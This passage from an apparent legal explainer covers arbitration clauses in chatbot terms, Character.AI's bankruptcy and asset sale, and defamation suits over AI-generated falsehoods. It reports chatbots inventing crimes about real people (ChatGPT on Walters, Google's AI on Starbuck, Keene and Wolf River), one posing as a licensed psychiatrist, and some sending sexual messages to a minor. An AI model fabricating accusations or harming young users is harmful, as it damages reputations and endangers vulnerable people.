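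Companies can also try to get a parent's consent. When someone spent $0.99 on an under-13 account at Roblox, a gaming platform, a pop-up asked the buyer to confirm that they were an adult and the child's parent or guardian, and that they agreed to the terms of use. The buyer clicked to agree (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026). A click like that does not show whether it was made by a parent or the child.

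### Relatives and bystanders

An arbitration clause ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. A.F. and A.R. had not accepted Character.AI's terms, but this did not help them much because they were suing on their children's behalf. The company argued that the children were the real plaintiffs, so the children's agreement to the terms governed the claims. A parent who sues for their own losses is in a better position to avoid arbitration.

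A user's death makes this harder. In many states, the estate can pursue the claim the user would have had, and close relatives can sue for what the death cost them. The estate generally takes on the user's contracts, but state courts disagree about whether those contracts also bind the relatives. Ohio's highest court decided in 2007 that a worker could not sign away his survivors' right to sue in court, while the Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration agreement bound his family in their wrongful death suit. If the gas in the earlier example had killed Ana, her children in Ohio could probably have taken their own claim to court despite the terms she accepted, but a family in Texas might have had to arbitrate.

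Someone whom a chatbot defames may never have used it or agreed to any terms, but large companies have so many customers that this person may be one of them. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine, which used AI to summarize results, had confused him with a man of nearly the same name who was convicted in a terrorism case. The harm he complained of came from other people's searches. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland nevertheless sent the dispute to arbitration under Microsoft's terms, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had defamed him.

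In 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Battle's case probably came out differently because he was suing the company whose terms he had accepted, while these users were suing over a product they got from OpenAI. The judge dismissed the users' antitrust claim in the same ruling.

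Google in the Texas case, like Microsoft in the ChatGPT case, was a separate company with a stake in someone else's chatbot. Courts sometimes let a defendant that didn't sign a contract use its arbitration clause if the claims against that defendant depend on the contract or are closely tied to claims against a company that did sign. Character Technologies argued that the claims against Google and the founders were "entirely derivative" of the claims against it. The court did not have to examine that argument closely because the parents had conceded the question of who should decide. If courts accept the argument, one arbitration clause can keep claims against every company behind a product out of court.

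### Unfair terms, harassment and delay

A court can refuse to enforce an arbitration clause that is unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair. Most states look for unfairness both in how the company obtained the user's agreement and in the terms themselves. Consumers cannot negotiate a chatbot's terms of service, which helps show that the agreement was obtained unfairly. That argument is weaker if users can opt out of arbitration, and Character.AI's current terms let them do so for 30 days, according to ConductAtlas. A class-action waiver alone is usually not enough to show that the terms are unfair, because the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule against such waivers in consumer contracts. If the contract has a delegation clause, the arbitrator, rather than the court, may decide whether the arbitration clause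 is unconscionable.

Users can also argue that they never saw the terms. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to enforce a clause in xAI's terms that would have moved a user's suit to Texas. The judge found that the screens of xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, as reported in Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Courts apply a similar test to arbitration clauses. The Texas families would have struggled to make this argument for J.F., who had to tick a box next to a link to the terms.

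Congress created a broader exception in 2022 with the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act. People who allege such conduct can choose to go to court even if they had agreed to arbitrate. A judge must decide whether the exception applies, even if the contract leaves that question to the arbitrator. A California state judge applied the act in the case of a boy who said a predator had exploited him on Roblox, according to Levin Law, a firm that represents plaintiffs.

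J.F.'s mother alleged that chatbots had sent him sexual messages, including some about incest, but her claim is harder to fit under the act. The act relies on other federal, tribal and state laws to define harassment, which legislators mostly wrote with human harassers in mind. In the Roblox case, the harasser was a person. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's messages can amount to harassment and, if so, whose conduct that is.

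A company can also lose its right to arbitrate by waiting too long. In September 2026, a divided federal appeals court held that Roblox had given up that right in a proposed class action by litigating for nearly a year and asking the trial court to reject the claims on the merits (California Courts, *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first*, 2026). Character Technologies avoided this problem in Texas by requesting arbitration three months after the complaint.

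### Developers' terms

Not every AI developer requires arbitration. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required it for most disputes with American users, barred class actions, and let new users opt out within 30 days. Anthropic's and Google's general consumer terms in 2025 sent disputes to California courts instead. All three companies capped damages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cap was $100 or what the user had recently paid, whichever was more, and Google's was at least $200. An injured user of Claude or Gemini might therefore have avoided A.F.'s seven months of delay but still faced the kind of cap she complained about.

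Opt-out rights probably protect few people. A.F.'s lawyers cited a survey by the law professor Roseanna Sommers to argue that 99% of American adults do not know they have accepted arbitration in terms of service. People who don't know about a clause are unlikely to write to a company within 30 days to reject it.

### Is arbitration worse for injured users?

The main arguments for arbitration are speed and cost. It spares both sides the long wait for a federal trial and involves less discovery and almost no appeals. JAMS limits a consumer's share of its fees to $250 when the company's contract requires arbitration, and the company pays the rest. Even A.F.'s lawyers accepted that arbitration might end the case sooner and lower legal costs. For someone with a $3,000 claim and no lawyer, it may be the only realistic option apart from small claims court.

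J.F. spent his time in the Texas case disputing whether he had to arbitrate at all, so the case did not test how quickly an arbitrator could have decided whether Character.AI was at fault. If a plaintiff contests the clause, arbitration adds a stage to the suit. The savings from arbitration also matter less in a case about a child's psychiatric injuries, where both sides need experts and the plaintiff needs the company's internal records.

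Plaintiffs' lawyers have used arbitration fees to pressure companies. If thousands of customers file separate demands at once, the company owes fees on each before anyone considers whether the claims are good. Amazon dropped arbitration from its customer terms in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 demands, mostly over recordings made by its Echo speakers. This tactic works for large groups with small, nearly identical complaints, such as a privacy violation that affected every user, but it gives much less leverage to a few families with severe and very different injuries. Some companies also now require arbitrators to handle mass filings in batches.

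A.F.'s lawyers exaggerated some of their objections. They said that the company gets to choose the arbitrator. The company does choose the arbitration provider in its contract, but JAMS rules normally let both sides strike names from a list of candidates. The lawyers also called awards unappealable. A court can set an award aside for fraud or bias, but not merely because the arbitrator misread the law, so in practice a family that loses on a legal error has little recourse.

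Their objection to secrecy is stronger. Court cases can end in secrecy too, as Garcia's did with a confidential settlement, but hers produced a published order that other families' lawyers can cite. The Texas arbitrator ruled in J.F.'s favor on a question that affects every child who has clicked through a chatbot's terms, but no other arbitrator or judge has to follow that ruling, so the next family will have to argue the point again.

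## Character.AI's bankruptcy: suits against a company without money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Garcia, the Texas families and others. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts or sells its business under court supervision. Judge Brendan Shannon is overseeing the case, No. 26-11603. People the app harmed before the filing can still claim money from the company, but they have to follow bankruptcy rules and may collect only part of what they are owed.

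### Why the company filed

Character Technologies explained its bankruptcy somewhat differently to the press and to the court. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company put its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

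The company's finances fit the second explanation better. Adams gave the figures in a court declaration, which Bot Mutiny summarized from reporting by the news site 404 Media. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company cut computing costs to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month in August. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

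The lawsuits may have done more to prevent a rescue. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an investment bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors from August 2025 and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The report draws on a declaration by the company's current banker, Adam Dunayer, who wrote that those approached felt "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". Dunayer was describing another bank's work, and he wanted to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough. Investors who disliked the company's losses might also have found the lawsuits an easier reason to give.

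### What creditors could share

Character.AI still had $59.4 million in cash, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). At August's rate of loss, that would have lasted about seven months. The company also had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The debt figure probably comes from the petition form, on which a company ticks a broad range, in this case $50 million to $100 million. Injury claims that no court has decided are also hard to value.

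Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology, and paid $7.5 million of it before the bankruptcy. It also hired most of the staff. According to the deal's term sheet, Disney expected to spend about $180 million over three years on pay and retention bonuses for roughly 65 of them (Rijo, 2026, *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*). That money goes directly to the employees, so creditors can't reach it. As in the 2024 Google deal, a much richer company hired key staff and licensed the technology without buying the business that families were suing.

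Disney did not want the app, the brand or the users' chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for those with an offer of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character Technologies' statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bidder was three weeks old. Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

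The sales and the money Disney still owes would bring in about $37 million in new cash. The company's running costs and its lawyers' and bankers' fees reduce what is left for creditors.

### What the filing does to an injury claim

Suppose a family in Ohio sued Character Technologies in September 2026 over harm to their daughter. Bankruptcy's automatic stay would have halted their suit against the company on October 12, without a ruling from the Ohio judge. The stay also prevents other families from filing new suits against the company over harm before that date. The bankruptcy judge can lift the stay for good cause, for example to let a plaintiff pursue the company's liability insurance. If a family's deadline for suing passes during the stay, federal law gives them at least 30 days to sue after they receive notice that the stay has ended.

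The Ohio family also has to file a proof of claim, a form that states what the company owes them and why. In a Chapter 11 case, the court sets the deadline, called the bar date. Government agencies get at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing; here, that means until at least April 2027. A creditor who misses the bar date usually gets nothing unless the judge excuses the delay. Many states give children extra time to sue, but a bar date normally applies to children too.

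Some families may never hear about the deadline. A bankrupt company must directly notify the creditors it knows about, but a public announcement can be enough for the rest. Character Technologies said its 163 million users were not creditors and proposed to inform them through a blog post and a link in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Parents who deleted the app after their child was hurt are unlikely to see that link, though mailing every user would be expensive and most have no claim.

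The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in *In re Grossman's* (2010), an asbestos case, that a claim can arise when someone is exposed to a harmful product, even if the injury appears years later. If a court applied this rule to chatbots, a teenager who used Character.AI in 2025 and became ill in 2028 might already have had a claim in 2026. The court in *Grossman's* added that judges must consider, before cutting off such a claim, whether the person received fair notice.

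In bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes. Injury claims are normally general unsecured claims, so they rank with unpaid suppliers and ahead only of shareholders and a few others. If $40 million remained for $200 million in unsecured claims, each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million award would collect $1 million.

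A bankruptcy judge cannot try a personal injury or wrongful death claim, or set its value for payment. Federal law requires a trial in a federal district court, either where the bankruptcy is pending or where the claim arose, and the Delaware district court decides which. The Ohio family would keep any right they had to a jury, but they might have to travel to Delaware. The limited money available would also give both sides a strong reason to settle before trial.

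### The earlier settlements and other defendants

It is not publicly known whether all the families who settled in January 2026 have received their money. Some settlements were still incomplete at the end of July, when Character Technologies and Google had signed agreements with the Colorado children but were waiting for judges to approve them, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Courts review settlements with minors to protect the child, and the review meant these families were still waiting less than three months before the bankruptcy.

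If Character Technologies had not paid its share by October 12, the families became unsecured creditors for that amount. Even a family that had been paid could have to return the money, because a bankrupt company can sometimes recover a payment it made to a creditor in the 90 days before filing if the payment gave that creditor more than others in the same position would get. Those 90 days began on July 14, so they would include any payment the company made after the Colorado judges approved the settlements. The rule does not normally apply to money paid by an insurer or by Google.

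It is also unclear how many private suits were pending when the company filed for bankruptcy. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* describes other litigation as ongoing after the January settlements, but doesn't list the suits. The company has to list them in its bankruptcy disclosures, but it had not filed its schedules of assets and liabilities by October 13.

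The automatic stay usually protects only the bankrupt company, so a family that has not settled can generally still sue Google or the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. A judge can extend the stay to other defendants in unusual circumstances, such as when the bankrupt company would have to pay any judgment against them. Startups often promise to cover their officers' legal costs, and such a promise would give the founders an argument for an extension. The bankruptcy is unlikely to free them from these suits permanently, because the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a Chapter 11 plan cannot cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent.

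These defendants have more money, but a family would face the same disputes as in Garcia over Google's role and the court's power over the founders. The family would also need records from Character Technologies. The stay does not normally prevent a plaintiff from seeking those records for use against someone else, but the company has lost most of its employees and is about to sell its platform.

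### The states' suits

States have also sued the company. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide and self-injury and exposes minors to sexual content. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

The automatic stay has an exception for governments that enforce laws protecting public health, safety or consumers. Kentucky can therefore continue its suit and ask a judge to order changes to the app or decide how much the company owes in penalties. But it has to wait with the other creditors to collect the penalties. A court can also refuse to apply the exception if it decides that a state is mainly pursuing its own financial interests.

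The company listed Kentucky and Pennsylvania among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, according to Rijo. The states and the families may compete for the same money. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets and distributes the proceeds, generally paying claims for compensation before penalties. Chapter 11 has no such automatic rule, so a large penalty could reduce what families receive unless a state agrees to let the families be paid first.

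A court order to change the app would also lose much of its value if Character Technologies no longer ran it, so the attorneys general had good reason to seek protections in the sale. On October 14, they told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They did not object to a sale at that point but reserved the right to do so. They also wanted any buyer to honor users' opt-outs (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026).

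Later that month, 39 states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules. One complaint was that Disney would keep the staff it had hired and receive a $700,000 fee even if it was outbid (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). Judge Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on November 4. The next day the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the app and other assets. Rijo found that it included none of the nine conditions the states had set for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data.

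In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, according to Dupré. On December 2, the company announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. This addresses a central demand, but it may not help children who signed up as adults. It also leaves open who will preserve the chats that aren't transferred, which could be the best evidence a family has.

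### Selling the app "free and clear"

In its sale notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, creditors make their claims against the money from the sale instead of against the buyer. A buyer usually pays more for a business if the seller's old debts do not come with it.

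Even outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets usually does not take on its liabilities. The exceptions are known as successor liability. A buyer can be liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the deal was really a merger or a fraud, or if the buyer is the old company under a new name. California adds another exception. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The California Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which had continued to make the same line of ladders under the same name.

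Smirks and Pangs plans to run the same app under the same name, so outside bankruptcy an injured user in California could have made a similar argument. A "free and clear" order would probably defeat that argument. In a 2003 case about Trans World Airlines, the appeals court that covers Delaware held that a sale under such an order can protect the buyer from claims over the seller's conduct, including employees' discrimination claims. So a family whose child was harmed in 2025 could claim a share of the sale money but probably could not sue the new owner.

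The protection has limits. General Motors sold its main business through bankruptcy in 2009 without telling car owners about a dangerous ignition switch. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2016 that the sale order could not block the claims of owners who had been denied fair notice. Families who never learned of Character.AI's bankruptcy could make the same argument, but they would have to show that the company knew or should have known about them. The new owner is also responsible for what it does after the purchase, so if it keeps a dangerous design and a child is hurt in 2027, the family can sue it.

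Disney, by contrast, is licensing technology and does not plan to run Character.AI, so a family would have little basis for calling Disney the successor. Its purchase also includes certain legal claims that belong to Character Technologies. The company has not identified them in its announcement. Buyers sometimes acquire such claims so that nobody can later use them against the buyer.

The court had not approved either sale by early December. The November notice set the hearing for December 3 and 4, but the company's December 2 statement gives December 7 and 8. Both sales were expected to close around December 31. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, a company called Immersive Holdings can buy the platform.

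### Lovo's Chapter 7 filing

Bankruptcy can pause a suit against a much smaller AI company too. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voiceover company, accusing it of training its system on actors' voices without proper permission. Judge J. Paul Oetken in Manhattan planned to hear Lovo's motion to dismiss on June 16, 2026. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy before the hearing, and Oetken stayed the case on May 28, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

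Lovo reported assets of $245,224, almost 14 times its reported liabilities of $17,788, so those liabilities evidently do not include any substantial amount for the actors' claims. Lovo may have filed for bankruptcy mainly because of the cost of the suit or the risk of losing it. Character Technologies, by contrast, was losing millions of dollars a month on its ordinary business.

The actors can file claims in the bankruptcy, but if the figures are right, at most about $227,000 would remain for them after the listed debts and before the trustee's fees. The rule that gives personal injury claimants a right to trial in district court may not apply to their claims, because courts disagree about whether it covers injuries that are not physical. A company does not receive a discharge in Chapter 7, so Lovo would still owe whatever it failed to pay. But once the trustee has distributed Lovo's assets,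 the actors would have little reason to keep suing the company.

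## Walters v. OpenAI and the defamation suits

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement that ChatGPT produced about him. Unlike Garcia, the Texas families and the voice actors who sued Lovo, he got a ruling on the merits. A Georgia judge rejected his claim on three separate grounds in May 2025, after the case had spent time in federal court, survived a motion to dismiss and gone through discovery. His case gives some reason to doubt that procedure is the main obstacle to holding AI developers liable.

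### A false summary

Walters hosts nationally syndicated programs about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a suit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then pasted a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT responded that it could not access the internet or read the document. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary that described the suit as being about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it named as Walters.

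Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew what the suit was about. Within an hour and a half, he worked out that the accusation was false. Walters could still sue, because a statement can be defamatory even if only one person besides its target reads it.

### OpenAI's owners and the detour through federal court

Walters filed in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia. In July 2023 OpenAI removed the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. To stay in federal court under diversity jurisdiction, OpenAI had to show that, unlike Walters, it was not a citizen of Georgia.

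Establishing citizenship would have been easy for a corporation, which is a citizen only of the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. But Walters had sued OpenAI, L.L.C., which shares the citizenship of all its owners. If an owner is itself an LLC, the court has to look at that company's owners too, and so on. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, OpenAI's first filing listed at least a dozen places, including Alaska, Arizona and California, but not Georgia.

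In September 2023, Judge Michael Brown ordered OpenAI to name every member and give the facts that established each one's citizenship, not just a list of states, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2023) reported. He gave the company "one last chance" to do so by October 6. Federal judges are strict about this because the parties cannot give a federal court jurisdiction it lacks, even by agreement. If OpenAI had overlooked a member who was a Georgia citizen, a court could have thrown out a judgment years later.

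OpenAI gave up its attempt to stay in federal court. It told Judge Brown that it was "not in a position to provide further information beyond its prior filings", and he sent the case back to Gwinnett County on October 25, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minor Third-Order-Procedure Decision in Walters v. OpenAI Large Libel Models Lawsuit* says OpenAI gave up because it was unwilling to disclose its owners. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether it knew who all of them were.

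The division between Character Technologies, its founders and Google gave the defendants in Garcia's case arguments for dismissal, whereas OpenAI's layers of ownership kept it from having Walters's case heard in federal court, as it preferred. The detour through federal court took about three and a half months. Walters asked for his costs and legal fees, Brown refused without giving reasons, and the Eleventh Circuit told Brown to explain the refusal.

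Back in state court, OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss. Judge Tracie Cason denied it in January 2024 in a single page "without much explanation", according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* (2024). After discovery, OpenAI asked for summary judgment in November 2024. Cason granted it on May 19, 2025, just over two years after Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT.

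### Would a reasonable reader have believed it?

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it to describe "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's client alert, identifies four facts behind this conclusion:

- ChatGPT's output had warned Riehl that it could not open the document.
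- OpenAI's terms of use stated that answers might be inaccurate.
- Riehl had a copy of the real complaint.
- He quickly recognized the answer as invented.

Most of these facts were specific to Riehl. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and reads that she once embezzled money. The employer has no document to check, and the chatbot gives no sign that it lacks the information. The only warning is the general one in the terms of use. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if that were enough, no one could win a suit like this. A newspaper could hardly escape liability by printing a notice on every page that its articles may contain errors.

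Cason also gave weight to the fact that Riehl did not believe the answer. Courts in other states may not. In Delaware, a plaintiff has to show that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, but does not have to show that the actual reader believed it.

### Was OpenAI at fault?

In Georgia, a defamation plaintiff has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Judge Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. Walters also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, the false answers that chatbots invent.

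Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the system would sometimes produce falsehoods. Judge Cason replied that under this standard a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error, however careful it was. Such a rule would impose strict liability, which Georgia does not apply to defamation.

Another plaintiff could fix the lack of evidence by hiring an expert. Cason's rejection of strict liability is a point of law and would apply to other plaintiffs in Georgia if higher courts agreed with it. Plaintiffs could still argue, more narrowly, that the developer failed to take a particular precaution, such as blocking a false claim after the victim reported it. Comparing the developer with the rest of the industry may not help them, however. Goldman notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it "essentially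 sets its own industry standard".

Walters also had to meet a higher standard because he was a public figure, at least on gun rights. By his own account, 1.2 million people listened to each 15-minute segment of his program. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials who sue for defamation to prove "actual malice", and in 1967 it extended the rule to public figures. A defendant acts with actual malice, with or without spite, by making a statement while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

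Editors usually read a newspaper article before publication, but ChatGPT generated its answer to Riehl on the spot, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false. Almost any public figure would face this difficulty when suing over a chatbot's first false statement. A plaintiff can more easily argue that a company knew about a falsehood if the victim complained and the chatbot kept repeating it.

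### Was Walters harmed?

Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. He argued that the court should presume harm because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia also requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction before seeking punitive damages, and Walters had not done so. The ruling on damages has little bearing on a plaintiff who lost customers or a job.

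Each of Cason's three grounds was enough on its own to defeat Walters's claim. But a private person with a documented loss, whose customers believed what they read, could argue that most of the decision does not apply to their case.

### How the other suits have gone

| Suit | Court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia state court | OpenAI won on the merits in May 2025 |
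| Battle v. Microsoft | Federal court in Maryland | In arbitration since October 2024, with no reported outcome |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Delaware state court | Settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota state court | Pending; returned from federal court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware state court | Pending; Google's motion to dismiss failed in July 2026 |
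| Keene v. Google | Federal court in Illinois | Pending; part of the suit survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026 |

Only Battle has lost access to a court on procedural grounds, because he had accepted Microsoft's arbitration clause. Procedure has delayed the other suits but has not ended a claim. The six suits suggest that proving fault is a bigger obstacle in defamation cases than getting into court, but they are too few to support a general rule and leave out people who could not afford to sue. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms defending OpenAI against Walters.

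Defamation plaintiffs have some procedural advantages over families like Garcia's. Many never accepted the developer's terms. They can often use a screenshot to prove what the system produced, without waiting for discovery. The company that built the model usually also runs the service, so plaintiffs don't have to trace responsibility through a separate startup.

The Wall Street Journal noted in October 2025 that no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. No award has been publicly reported since.

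### Wolf River's lost contracts

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, noticed that customers were canceling contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Some customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google displays above its search results. In its complaint, the company says that none of the sources cited in the summaries contained the accusation.

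Wolf River has the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. In March 2025 a customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the information was false. The company also does not appear to be a public figure, so it may have to prove only negligence.

The company sued in a Minnesota state court that month. Google tried to move the case to federal court, and the two sides spent seven months arguing about whether it had done so in time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reprints much of the decision. A defendant generally has 30 days to remove a case after receiving a document showing that federal court is available. Wolf River served its complaint on March 14 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google filed its notice of removal on June 9, six days after Wolf River raised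 its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million.

Google argued that the letter had not clearly stated what Wolf River was seeking. Judge Jeffrey Bryan disagreed because the letter named a sum more than 300 times the $75,000 minimum. Google also pointed out that Wolf River was an LLC and that the complaint did not identify its owners' citizenship. Bryan rejected that argument because Google had not claimed to have learned anything new about the owners before it removed the case. On January 9, 2026, he sent the suit back to state court.

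The missed deadline may affect the outcome. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily than state judges, especially on procedural grounds. The dispute also delayed a decision on whether Google was negligent, and no ruling on that question has been reported since the case returned to Minnesota.

### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in Delaware Superior Court in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Fortune reported that he asked for more than $5 million. Meta settled four months later and hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its AI, so no court decided whether it had defamed him.

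He sued Google in the same court in October 2025. Delaware was a good choice for a plaintiff who wanted to stay in state court, because federal law generally prevents a defendant from removing a case on diversity grounds if it is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Meta and the companies that own Google are all Delaware corporations.

The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google did not argue that any of them were true. It moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people had read the statements, that Google had acted with actual malice, or that he had suffered a loss. The motion did not rely on Section 230. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments in July 2026 (Adams,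 2026).

Part of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot he was suing over. According to his complaint, the output of Google's AI included a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and a description of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before discovery. Delaware courts require only that the plaintiff could possibly win, whereas federal courts require a plausible claim.

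These supposed admissions are unlikely to be strong evidence at trial. A language model generates text that fits the conversation, and it normally lacks reliable information about why its developers trained it as they did or how many people received a particular answer. If Google's records contradict the figure of 2.8 million, Starbuck will need other evidence that people read the statements. Two people approached him in 2025 about things they had seen, but his lawyer acknowledged that identifying and questioning them could be difficult.

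His complaints to Google are better evidence. He first objected publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee corresponded with him for about two months before she resigned, writing that she had tried to help but failed. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. The court has not seen the letters, but if they identified the same falsehoods, Google had the kind of warning that OpenAI never received from Walters.

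Starbuck must also prove that the people responsible for publishing the statements knew they were false or acted recklessly. At a newspaper, that person might be the editor who approved the story. No one at Google approved a sentence about Starbuck, so the court may have to decide whether it is enough that a lawyer or engineer knew of the problem and did nothing. Adams found little case law on how this rule applies to AI. Google could also argue that it had no practical way to stop the falsehoods, because a model can phrase the same accusation in countless ways.

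Google relied heavily on Walters, but Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence about what Riehl saw and believed. Other judges may well follow Adams's reasoning. A developer would then have to hand over internal records before it could use arguments like OpenAI's, which would give plaintiffs more bargaining power even if they eventually lost.

### Later rulings on warnings

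James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued Google in Illinois, alleging that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google removed the case to federal court in September 2025, and it stayed there. A year later, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it survive a motion to dismiss under the stricter federal standard, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google had pointed to a notice that its AI "may include mistakes", but whether the notice had appeared was in dispute, and Durkin could not resolve that question at that stage.

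Keene also has to prove actual malice, and he too relies on his complaints to the company. In his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, he alleges that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error" in 2025, and that AI Overviews were still producing false statements about him in late September 2026. Some of the newer statements are about other subjects, such as drug and gun dealing, and Google could argue that a complaint about invented murders did not warn it about those.

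On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed, Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, treating the overviews as statements in their own right and finding that they gave readers no sign that they might be unreliable.

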